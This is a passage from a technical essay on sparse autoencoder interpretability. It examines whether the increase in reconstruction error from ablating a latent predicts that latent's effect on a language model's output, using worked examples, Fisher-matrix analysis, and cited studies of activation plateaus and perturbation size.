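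A perturbation can lower the error. Raising a latent does so whenever the increase is positive but smaller than $2(e \cdot d_i)$. At the optimum with a sparsity penalty, raising an active latent by $\lambda/2$ reduces the error by $\lambda^2/4$, because it undoes some of the shrinkage. Ablating a latent also lowers the error if the reconstruction overshoots along $d_i$ by more than half the latent's value. For example, if $z_i = 1$ and $e \cdot d_i = -0.8$, zeroing the latent lowers the error by 0.6.

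### A worked example

Consider an activation made of two latents, A and B, with decoder directions of length 1 at right angles. A has the value 10, B has the value 1, and the residual is zero:

$$x = 10\,d_A + 1\,d_B$$

The rest of the network computes a single number, with a gain of 0 on A and a gain of 5 on B:

$$g(x) = 0 \cdot (d_A \cdot x) + 5 \cdot (d_B \cdot x) = 5$$

| Latent | Value | Gain | Error increase after zero ablation | Change in output |
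|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Ablating A removes 99% of the activation's squared length but doesn't change the output, while ablating B removes the remaining 1% and reduces the output from 5 to 0. An autoencoder that hadn't learned B would still capture 99% of this activation by the measure in *Llama Scope*, but splicing in its reconstruction would reduce the output to 0.

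Adding the same amount of noise to each latent doesn't correct the ranking. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the expected reconstruction error by 0.25 for each latent, but the output doesn't change when the noise is added to A and varies with a standard deviation of 2.5 when it is added to B.

If we swap the gains, the error increases are still 100 and 1, but the output changes are now 50 and 0, so the two rankings agree. For any linear read-out with weights $w$, ablating feature $i$ changes the output by $|z_i (w \cdot d_i)|$. The error increase depends on $z_i$ but not on $w \cdot d_i$.

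The formula would also be misleading in the language-model example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The first-ranked latent barely affected the output, while ablating the 23rd-ranked one raised the word's probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Yet the squared-size part of the error increase would be 16 times as large for the first-ranked latent.

### Where the formula changes

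**Perturbing before a TopK step.** The derivation assumes that the other latents keep their values. If a researcher instead perturbs the numbers that go into a TopK step, lowering latent $i$ far enough drops it from the top $k$ and lets in another latent $j$, with some value $t$. The reconstruction then changes by $t d_j - z_i d_i$, and the error increase is

$$R = \lVert z_i d_i - t d_j \rVert_2^2 + 2e \cdot (z_i d_i - t d_j)$$

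Suppose $z_i = 3$ and $t = 2$, with the two directions at right angles. If the residual was zero, the newcomer adds its own error, so the total rises by 13 instead of 9. If the residual was exactly $2d_j$, the newcomer removes that residual, so the total rises by only 5. This second case may be common for latents just below the cut-off, since Gao and colleagues found that using slightly more than $k$ latents after training reduced the error, although using many more made it much worse.

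Noise at this stage no longer gives every latent the same score. A latent far below the cut-off stays at zero unless the noise lifts it into the top $k$, so its score depends on how close it usually comes to being active.

**Nonlinear decoders.** If the decoder is a nonlinear function $f$, changing a latent shifts the reconstruction by some vector $u$, and the error increase is $\lVert u \rVert_2^2 - 2(e \cdot u)$. The algebra is the same as before, but $u$ no longer has to be proportional to $\Delta$, and it can depend on the values of the other latents. When the residual is zero, small noise gives approximately

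$$\mathbb{E}[R_i] \approx \sigma^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \right\rVert_2^2$$

The score now reflects how sensitive the decoder is to each latent, and this sensitivity can vary greatly between latents. In Asperti's variational autoencoder for handwritten digits, for example, the encoder sets how much noise to add to each latent. The average variance of this noise was between 0.006 and 0.057 for the eight latents in use. For the eight unused latents it was between 0.96 and 1.00, and the noise had no effect on the decoder's output. In a sparse autoencoder with directions of length 1, noise of variance 1 would raise the expected error by 1 for every latent, used or not. A noise test can therefore find unused latents in Asperti's network but not in a standard sparse autoencoder.

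A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a layer's output, $y$, from that layer's input. The residual becomes $e = y - \hat{y}$, and with a linear decoder the formula for $R_i$ keeps the same form. The error increase now measures how much a latent contributes to predicting the layer's output, so it carries some information about the network's processing, which an ordinary autoencoder's error doesn't.

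Even with a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, a rise in error doesn't show that the layer uses the ablated latent's feature. Suppose two features always occur together in the training data and the layer responds to only one of them. A transcoder could base a latent on the other feature and predict the layer's output equally well. Ablating that latent would raise the transcoder's error, but removing its feature from the real layer's input wouldn't change the layer's output. Even if the latent matches what the layer does, later layers may not use that part of the layer's output.

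## The case for using reconstruction error as a proxy

The formula for the increase in reconstruction error does not involve the later layers, so the increase can predict an effect on the output only if something about trained networks links the two. There are several reasons to expect such a link, and some measurements support them.

### Small changes to the activation

The most precise argument concerns small changes. Suppose the activation of a language model moves from $x$ to $x + \delta$, and let $p$ be the distribution over next tokens. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is zero when $\delta$ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero too. For a small change, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

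$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F\, \delta$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the output, pulled back to this layer through the derivatives of the later layers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that $F$ is exactly the curvature of the divergence at $\delta = 0$, even though computing it requires only first derivatives of the network.

Changing latent $i$ by $\Delta$ shifts the activation by $\Delta d_i$, which gives

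$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^2 s_i, \qquad s_i = d_i^\top F\, d_i$$

The number $s_i$ is the network's sensitivity to the latent's direction. As the activation moves along $d_i$, each token's logit changes at some rate, and $s_i$ is the variance of those rates, weighted by each token's current probability. If every logit rises at the same rate, $s_i$ is zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

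If the decoder direction has length 1 and there is no residual term, the error increase $R_i$ is $\Delta^2$, so the output effect is about $\tfrac{1}{2} s_i R_i$. If $F$ is a constant $c$ times the identity matrix, the network is equally sensitive in every direction and $s_i = c$ for every latent. If $c$ is also the same on every input, the output effect is always $c/2$ times the error increase, so both measures rank the latents identically.

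The quadratic formula works well for small changes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured divergences for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with a median of 1.000. The formula can fail for large changes, and zeroing a strongly active latent may be one.

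The condition on $F$ is much harder to defend. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed $F$ exactly for GPT-2 small. At every layer they studied, it differed from the closest multiple of the identity by more than 97% of its own size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The most sensitive direction is therefore at least 17 times as sensitive as the average one. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about eight directions out of 4,096, although their approximation for these models could resolve only 50.

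Sensitivity also changes from one input to the next. Suppose that moving one unit along $d_i$ raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Then $s_i$ is 0.25 if the token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 if it has a probability of 0.01. The same change to the latent affects the output about 25 times less in the second case, even though it increases reconstruction error by the same amount.

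*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this as a mismatch in how sparse autoencoders are trained, because minimising squared error may not preserve distances measured by changes in the model's predictions. Weighting the error by $F$ would remove the mismatch, but computing $F$ requires the later layers, which the reconstruction test was meant to avoid using.

### When the rankings agree anyway

The proxy can still be useful when $F$ is not uniform, because ranking latents only requires $s_i$ to be similar across their decoder directions. A direction that spreads across many eigenvectors of $F$ averages their sensitivities. For a 768-dimensional matrix that deviates from the identity by exactly 97%, the sensitivities of random directions have a standard deviation of only 20% of their mean. This rises to 36% at a deviation of 99% and to 114% at 99.9%.

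Training fits decoder directions to patterns in the activations, so they aren't random, and the later layers may have learned to respond to some of those patterns in particular. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions from sparser autoencoders, which have fewer active latents per input, had stronger effects on the output.

Even quite different sensitivities won't change the ranking if the latents differ more in size. Suppose the change to latent $i$ is larger than the change to latent $j$. The local formula puts them in the same order as the error increase whenever

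$$\frac{\Delta_i^2}{\Delta_j^2} > \frac{s_j}{s_i}$$

For example, if the squared change is 100 times as large for $i$ as for $j$, then $i$ has the larger effect on the output unless the network is at least 100 times as sensitive to $j$ as to $i$.

For a whole set of latents, it helps to take logarithms, because the log of the output effect is then the log of $\Delta^2$ plus the log of $s_i$, minus a constant. If size and sensitivity are unrelated, and $\sigma_\Delta$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of their logs, the correlation between the log of the error increase and the log of the output effect is

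$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\Delta^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

This correlation is 0.89 when size varies twice as much as sensitivity, and 0.71 when they vary equally. It is lower if the network tends to be more sensitive to small latents. For example, it falls from 0.71 to 0.5 when size and sensitivity vary equally and their logs have a correlation of −0.5.

Latents vary greatly in size. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), mean squared activation falls roughly as a power of a latent's rank, with an exponent between −1.03 and −1.27 in the middle of the ranking. Multiplying the rank by ten therefore makes mean squared activation 11 to 19 times smaller. But firing rates follow a similar power law, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, so much of this variation may come from how often latents fire. Averaged over all inputs, both the error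 increase and the output effect grow with the firing rate. The two averages could therefore agree well mainly because some latents fire far more often than others, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of how the network uses a latent when it fires.

The best evidence for the proxy avoids this problem by testing latents on inputs where they are active. Picozzi zeroed active latents in a TopK autoencoder on the language model Pythia-410M and measured the exact KL divergence each time. Over 303 ablations, activation size had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the divergence. For a TopK autoencoder, ranking latents by activation size should be close to ranking them by error increase. The quadratic formula, which accounts for sensitivity, reached 0.997.

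A correlation of 0.896 is high, and it suggests that differences in size outweighed differences in sensitivity here. But the 303 ablations covered only 57 latents at one layer of one model, and many were of the same latent at different strengths. The result would be more convincing if it held across several autoencoders and for per-latent averages.

Picozzi also points out that a network can compute exactly the same function with its activations in different coordinates, which limits what any such correlation can establish. In the earlier example, A has the value 10 and no effect on the output, while B has the value 1 and a gain of 5. Suppose we change the earlier layers to write B at 100 times its size, and the later layers to divide it by 100 before using it. The network's output is the same on every input, and ablating B still reduces it by 5. But the error increase for B goes from 1 to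 10,000, so B ranks far above A. If the proxy works in practice, it must be because training favours some sizes for a feature over others.

### The cost of unused activation

Training plausibly discourages a network from keeping large features it doesn't use. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that can produce such features. Where the model rescales its activations, a large unused feature also leaves less room for other features. And when features share dimensions through superposition, an unused feature interferes with useful ones. If a feature makes up a large part of the activation, the network therefore probably uses it.

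Bal's toy network reduced the directions of ten features almost to zero instead of representing all 32 a little less well. Its training loss gave each successive feature 10% less weight than the one before, and the ten dropped features all had less than a tenth of the top feature's weight.

This argument gives some reason to think that large features are useful, but it doesn't imply that small ones are useless. A later layer can amplify a small feature, and storing a feature at a small size takes smaller weights. The argument also doesn't distinguish features that later layers use from those they don't, whereas a latent's effect on the output depends only on the layers after it. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a feature that an early layer wrote for a middle layer to read can remain in the total after the middle layer has used it. Erasing it would also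 take weights, so training may leave it there.

Features that a network uses equally can also differ greatly in how much of the variance in its activations they explain. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. By the end of training, the network computed both with perfect accuracy on new data. The study then regressed the last hidden layer's activations on each feature and measured the variance explained.

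*Representation biases* (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, and uses this result to warn against treating variance as a measure of importance. Both features had the same role in that layer, since the network read a yes-or-no answer from each. If an ideal autoencoder had one latent for each feature, mean-ablating the easy latent would increase the error about ten times as much as mean-ablating the hard one, even though the network needs both to do its task.

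This was a small network trained on a synthetic task, so the factor of ten may not carry over to language models. But the result does show that ordinary training doesn't necessarily make a feature's size proportional to its use. The network learned the easy feature much sooner, so that feature's size may partly reflect when it was learned.

### Error and loss across autoencoders

Another argument is statistical. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoder while keeping the number of active latents fixed. They found a clean power-law relationship between reconstruction error and both of their splicing measures, the KL divergence and the rise in the model's loss. In these experiments, lower reconstruction error reliably went with better predictions.

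The relationship between reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions depended on the autoencoder's activation function and the number of active latents. At equal reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than autoencoders with other activation functions did. When Gao and colleagues allowed many more latents to be active after training, the loss worsened less than the reconstruction did.

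In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the residual into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. They added each part back to the reconstruction, spliced the result into the language model Gemma 2 9B, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, although the linear part may have contributed slightly more. They ran this test only at layer 20, with a range of autoencoders.

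These results support using reconstruction error to compare similar autoencoders, but they don't show that it can rank the latents within one. In a hypothetical network, activation variance could be split equally between directions that later layers use and directions they don't. Larger autoencoders capture both halves better, so the total error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, and the half that can affect the output falls in proportion, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. But in each autoencoder, half the latents may have no effect on the output, and removing one of them can raise the error as much as removing a latent that affects it.

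The local formula explains why totals can be so regular. The damage from a splice is about $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top F e$, so it stays proportional to the squared length of the residual as long as the residual keeps the same mix of directions. Making an autoencoder larger might change that mix only gradually, while a different activation function could change it more. Each of the two parts of the residual in the Gemma experiment also combines many directions, so high and low sensitivities can average out. A single latent has only one direction, so there is no such averaging.

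The effect of even a whole residual depends on its direction as well as its length. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's finding that autoencoder residuals raise a model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim found that residuals no longer looked unusually harmful with a better baseline for the perturbation directions, which Engels and colleagues describe as the difference between two random activations. So perturbations of equal length may have similar effects when they resemble natural differences between activations, but not when they point in arbitrary directions.

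Total error can also mislead when one direction dominates the activation. Delisle and Tan warn that reconstructing that direction accurately can hide substantial error in the other directions.

### A cheap first screen

The practical argument for the test is that it needs little computation. One pass through the autoencoder gives the values and the residual, and the formula then gives the error increase for every active latent. Measuring output effects by direct ablation takes a separate run of the later layers for each latent, or 8,192 runs for a text of 64 tokens with 128 active latents per token. Attribution patching, which estimates the output effects from one gradient, narrows the gap considerably but still needs a forward and a backward pass through the later layers.

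A test that takes little compute can be useful even if it ranks latents poorly, provided that it safely rules out latents that do nothing. Zero-ablating a latent that never fires changes neither the reconstruction error nor the model's output. Ruling out such latents could save a lot of work, because large autoencoders contain many of them. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, 7% of the latents, about 1.1 million, were still dead after steps to prevent this. They also cite a 34-million-latent autoencoder in which only 12 million were alive.

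For this purpose, though, reconstruction error is unnecessary, because counting how often each latent fires identifies the same latents and requires only the encoder. The result applies only to ablation on the kind of inputs tested. Clamping a silent latent to a non-zero value can still change the output, as it did for the two silent latents in Bal's toy network.

For latents that do fire, a small error increase gives a weaker guarantee. If the residual term is negligible and the change is small, the output effect is at most

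$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\, R_i$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. A researcher who knew $\lambda_{\max}$ could therefore safely discard latents with a small enough error increase. But finding $\lambda_{\max}$ again requires the later layers. The limit is also loose for most latents, because $\lambda_{\max}$ is so much larger than the average sensitivity. Without it, there is no principled cut-off, and a researcher who discards the lowest-ranked latents may lose some to which the network is highly sensitive.

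### Networks that output a reconstruction

When a network's output is a reconstruction, as in the networks studied by Asperti and by Miao and colleagues, the network's own reconstruction error can directly measure a causal effect. It can still miss some effects, because an ablation could change the output without making it a worse match for the input.

Bal's toy network belongs in this group because it is trained to reproduce its 32 input feature values. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 represented features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction by cosine similarity. To test whether the matched latent affected its feature, Bal used inputs where only that feature was active, set the latent to zero, and passed the altered reconstruction through the network's output stage.

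The result is a specificity ratio:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in the output for the matched feature}}{\text{average absolute change in the outputs for the other features}}$$

A high ratio means the ablation mainly affects the matched feature, while a ratio near 1 means it affects the matched feature about as much as any other. Bal compared an autoencoder that has 4 active latents per input with a deliberately weak one that has 13. The first two rows of the table are averages over three training runs.

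| | 4 active latents | 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.01064 | 0.00031 |
| Share of features with a match of at least 0.90 in cosine similarity | 100% | 11% |
| Median specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Matched latents that never fired for their feature | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

The weak autoencoder had 34 times less reconstruction error, presumably because it could use more latents at once. Yet in this test, zeroing 17 of its 22 matched latents changed nothing, because they didn't fire on any of 500 inputs that contained their feature. Low overall reconstruction error therefore didn't guarantee that the autoencoder's latents corresponded to the network's features.

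For individual latents, the audit is less damaging to the proxy than it might seem. Ablating a latent that doesn't fire on these inputs leaves the error unchanged, so the reconstruction test would have correctly identified all 17 as inert on them. The failure was in the match by cosine similarity. Averaging the error increase over ordinary inputs would mislead a researcher, though, because the same latent may fire there for a different feature. In the better autoencoder, for example, one of the two silent latents fired every time a feature pointing the opposite way was present, with a specificity of 535. Its average error increase would be well above zero, but a researcher couldn't tell from that number which feature the latent was firing for.

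The ratio measures how selective an effect is but not how large, so a tiny effect can score highly if the effects on other features are even smaller. A ratio of zero can mean either that the latent never fired or that it fired without affecting its feature, so Bal recommends reporting the firing rate with every ratio. The ratio can also be negative if ablation raises the output it should have lowered. One latent in the weak autoencoder scored −902.5.

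The figure of 17 out of 22 is also fragile. The paper's abstract describes the 17 features as having passed the 0.90 threshold for a good match, but the detailed results name only one that did. When Bal retrained the autoencoders with settings that made the results exactly reproducible, 18 features passed the threshold in the weak autoencoder, and only 3 of those had inert latents. The work has a single author. Its test presents features one at a time, so it can't detect effects that depend on several features together.

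Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only seven concepts had a reasonably close matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven latents was inert. The median specificity was 1.63, about a hundredth of the toy network's figure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.34, so these latents may have affected their own concepts no more than other concepts.

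## How the size of the perturbation shapes the result

Most of the tests so far set a latent to zero, but a researcher can also change a latent by a small amount. A small change can be informative if the researcher compares the response with the size of the change. The raw response alone can mislead, because small changes have small effects on everything, and a weak response might reflect the size of the change rather than the role of the latent.

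### Small changes have small effects

The error increase, $R_i = \Delta^2 \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2 - 2\Delta\,(e \cdot d_i)$, has a squared term and a linear term, and both shrink as $\Delta$ shrinks. The table is calculated for a decoder direction of length 1 and a reconstruction that falls short by 0.5 along that direction, so $e \cdot d_i = 0.5$.

| Change $\Delta$ | Squared term | Linear term | Error increase |
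|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| +0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |

For a change of −10, the squared term makes up most of the increase. For a change of −0.01, the linear term makes up 99% of it. The linear term is the larger of the two whenever

$$|\Delta| < \frac{2\,|e \cdot d_i|}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}$$

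which here means a change smaller than 1. Below that point, the test mostly measures how badly the encoder misjudged the latent's value. If the encoder had found the optimum with a sparsity penalty, $e \cdot d_i$ would be $\lambda/2$ for every active latent, and lowering each of them by the same small amount would give them all the same score.

Zero-mean noise removes the linear term only when averaged over many draws. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected error increase is 0.0001, but the linear term makes individual results vary by about 0.01. Estimating the average increase to within 10% would therefore take about a million draws. Applying each draw twice, once with each sign, cancels the linear term exactly, but the remaining score is the same for every latent.

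For small changes, the effect on a logit is proportional to $\Delta$, and the KL divergence is proportional to $\Delta^2$. If the change is ten times smaller, the logit effect is about ten times smaller and the KL divergence about a hundred times smaller.

A tiny effect doesn't show that a latent is inert, because the perturbation may also have been tiny. In the earlier worked example, latent B has a value of 1. Removing it lowers the output by 5, while reducing it by 1% lowers the output by 0.05. Dividing each effect by the change in B that caused it gives 5 both times. In practice, rounding limits how small a perturbation can be. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the available numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a coordinate of exactly 10 leaves it at 10.

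A perturbation along almost any direction changes the output a little, so a detectable effect doesn't show that a latent matters. With enough inputs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent.

### Statistical significance and effect size

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan". They zeroed each latent wherever it was active, kept the residual, and recorded the change in the logit for that word. As controls, they ablated latents with a similar average activation from the same autoencoder. Each test covered one layer of a language model with one set of autoencoders. In 178 of 208 tests, ablating the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did.

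That result shows a consistent difference, but the typical effect was often tiny. The medians below pool the latents from all layers.

| Model and autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Median logit change, single-word latents | Median logit change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
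| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.0024 in a word's logit reduces its odds by 0.24%, while a fall of 0.3744 reduces them by 31%. Yet every layer passed the test in the first case, and all but one passed in the second. The Llama layer that failed had only one latent to test.

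Cho and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on how the effects rank, so a significant result does not show that the effects are large. Dividing every effect by 1,000 would leave the p-value unchanged. The fall of 0.0024 is 40 times the control median, which is good evidence that these latents differ from the controls but not that a typical one has much influence on the output.

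There were also some large effects that the medians don't show. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, the mean fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Across all the models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 13% of content-noun latents and 58% of number latents.

The result also depends on which output is measured. A latent for "Manhattan" fires when the model reads that word and is predicting the next one. The test measures whether the model becomes less likely to predict "Manhattan" again, but the model may use the latent for something else. Similarly, Cho and colleagues describe the control latents as inert only on the logits they measured. A control latent for another concept could have a large effect on the predictions for other words.

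Early latents are another reason not to assume that a latent does nothing because ablating it barely changes the final logit. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating early latents changed the final logit 13 to 30 times less than ablating late ones. But it caused 7 to 16 times as much total disruption to the predictions that Cho and colleagues read off at intermediate layers, presumably in part because an early layer has more layers after it to disrupt.

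### Activation plateaus

A small change may also have little effect because a later layer's output doesn't change until the perturbation exceeds some threshold. Suppose a later layer computes the smaller of the latent's value $z_i$ and 2. If $z_i$ is 5, lowering it to 4 has no effect, but ablating it lowers the result from 2 to 0. A test that used only small changes would wrongly class this latent as inert, and so would any method that relied on the gradient at 5.

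In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for this kind of robustness in GPT-2 small. They took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, just before the model's second layer, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose. They called the flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

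A 40° rotation is a substantial change that moves the activation by 68% of its length. Applying it to an autoencoder's perfect reconstruction would create a squared error equal to 47% of the activation's squared length, with almost no effect on the output. However, the rotation spread the change over many features, so the result doesn't directly apply to ablating a single latent.

The proposed explanation is error correction. A network that computes with features in superposition needs to suppress the interference between them. A random perturbation adds a little to many features, and each addition may be small enough for the network to suppress. A perturbation concentrated on a few features should exceed that limit sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 responded sooner to rotations towards another real activation, but they later lost confidence in this comparison because Lee and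 Heimersheim found a flaw in the baseline.

They also acknowledged that the results might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unnatural activations. The flatness itself is weak evidence because KL divergence always starts with a slope of zero. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a similar step-like curve even when they perturbed the last layer, just before the model computes its logits, where no later layers remain to correct an error.

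Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the perturbed and original activations after the final layer instead. With this measure, the curve began with a slope rather than a flat line, then rose sharply. The plateau is thus better described as a region of low but nonzero sensitivity. Real activations still withstood larger perturbations than artificial ones, and this difference is stronger evidence for error correction than the shape of the KL curve is.

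A newer test measures whether networks respond differently to candidate feature directions than to other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations at an early layer toward each direction in a pair and toward mixtures of the two. It recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold, then fitted an exponent. An exponent of 2 means that a mixture crosses the threshold at the same angle as either pure direction, after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity. A higher exponent means that mixtures need a larger rotation, as expected if the model corrects errors and the pure directions are features.

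The mean exponent was 2.28 for the decoder directions of 33 highly active latents in Gemma-2-9B, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.14 to 2.47. It was 2.42 for directions built from pairs of texts that differ in one concept, a result that held across six models. It was 2.03 for both random directions and the directions of greatest variance.

The difference is statistically clear but modest. An exponent of 2.28 implies that an even mixture of two latents must be about 4% larger than a pure direction to cross the threshold, compared with 41% if each direction had a fully independent threshold. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that a search for directions that maximised the exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

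### When the change is too large

Larger changes can move an activation past a plateau, but they can also produce activations that would never occur in normal use. If such a change alters the output, the latent may have no special role, and the network may be responding to an input unlike anything in its training data.

Some perturbations give a latent a value it never normally takes. A latent with a ReLU can never be negative, but adding noise to a latent at zero makes it negative half the time. Mean ablation also produces such values for rare latents. A latent that is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest would be set to its mean of 0.1. Zero is a normal value for most latents, but zero ablation can still create an unusual combination, for instance by removing the latent for a city while leaving those for its landmarks active.

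An activation can be abnormal even when every latent has a normal value. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by replacing the active latents in a real activation with others that fire about as often, keeping the original values. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones. Choosing latents with more realistic angles between them strengthened the plateaus, but they were still weaker than the real ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) similarly reports that natural activations lie in regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations towards, while artificial activations with a similar distribution do not. Steering the model along a meaningful direction moves activations from one such region to another, so a large change can produce a different kind of response rather than a stronger version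 of the same one.

Rescaling can also make a latent look important when no later layer uses it. In the earlier example, latent A has the value 10 and no effect on the output, while B has the value 1. If the later layers first rescale the activation to a fixed length, ablating A makes both the rescaled B and the output about ten times as large. Reducing A by 1% raises the output by only about 1%. Ablation does change the output, but it does so by changing the activation's length, which doesn't show that the network uses what A represents.

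The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. Giglemiani and colleagues cite Lindsey's 2024 finding that ablating a latent affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did. Ablation subtracts $z_i$ from the latent's value and doubling adds $z_i$, so both raise the reconstruction error by $z_i^2$ when the residual is zero. The quadratic formula for KL divergence also predicts equal effects. Since the measured effects differed, either the formula is inaccurate for changes of this size or the performance measure responds differently from KL divergence.

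Resampling a latent's value from another input avoids values that the latent never takes, but the new value may still be unnatural in combination with the other latents' values. A dose-response test, which tries several sizes of change, can show whether the response is gradual or begins only at an extreme value.

### Dividing by the size of the change

Zero ablation moves the activation further for some latents than for others. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, sorted latents into tenths by how often they fire and measured this distance, called the perturbation norm. The median was 3.60 for the rarest tenth and 14.76 for the most frequent, or 4.1 times as large. If the network were equally sensitive to both groups, the quadratic formula would give the most frequent tenth about 17 times the KL divergence of the rarest.

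Noël then compared the rarest tenth of the trained latents with latents of similar frequency from an untrained autoencoder with random directions. Each ratio below is the median over all pairs of one trained and one random latent. A ratio above 1 means the trained latents had the larger effect.

| Measure | Ratio, trained to random | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
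| KL divergence per unit of perturbation norm | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

The same ablations therefore make the trained latents look less important than random ones by the raw measure, but more important after division by the norm, and both differences are statistically significant. The comparison involved only 40 trained and 35 random latents, and Noël advises treating any effect from a single set of texts as provisional. But differences between samples don't explain the reversal, because both measures use the same samples.

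Dividing by the norm doesn't fully remove the influence of size, because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes. For a decoder direction of length 1,

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{|\Delta|} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\Delta|\,s_i, \qquad \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\Delta^2} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the network's sensitivity to that direction. Only the second ratio is independent of size. The move from 0.683 to 1.687 suggests that ablating the random latents changed the activation about 2.5 times as much. Dividing by the norm a second time would therefore raise the ratio to roughly 4, though medians of ratios don't multiply exactly. For large changes the quadratic formula may fail, and then neither division isolates sensitivity. Reporting the raw effect and the norm separately lets readers try both.

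Changes with the same norm aren't always comparable either. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to an activation's direction with changes to its length in Pythia language models. When the changes were small, changing the direction raised the model's loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length. But changing the length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement more, and other model families behaved differently.

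Perturbation size also affects comparisons between autoencoders. Noël trained one autoencoder with 41 active latents per input and others with 82. The largest ratios came from comparisons involving the sparser autoencoder, probably because each of its active latents contributes more to the reconstruction, so ablating one removes more. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in TopK autoencoders, where the mean logit fell by 0.152 with 25 active latents and by 0.036 with 100. They found no such trend in autoencoders that give each latent its own activation threshold, so sparsity alone doesn't determine the size of the effect.

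### Importance and sensitivity

Raw and normalised effects answer different questions. The raw effect of ablating a latent at its usual values measures how much the network relies on it in ordinary use. The effect per unit of change measures how strongly the network would respond to a push of a given size along that direction. Suppose the quadratic formula holds exactly for two latents, P and Q:

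| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Usual value | 10 | 1 |
| Sensitivity $s_i$ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Raw KL divergence after ablation | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| KL divergence divided by the norm | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| KL divergence divided by the squared norm | 0.005 | 0.025 |

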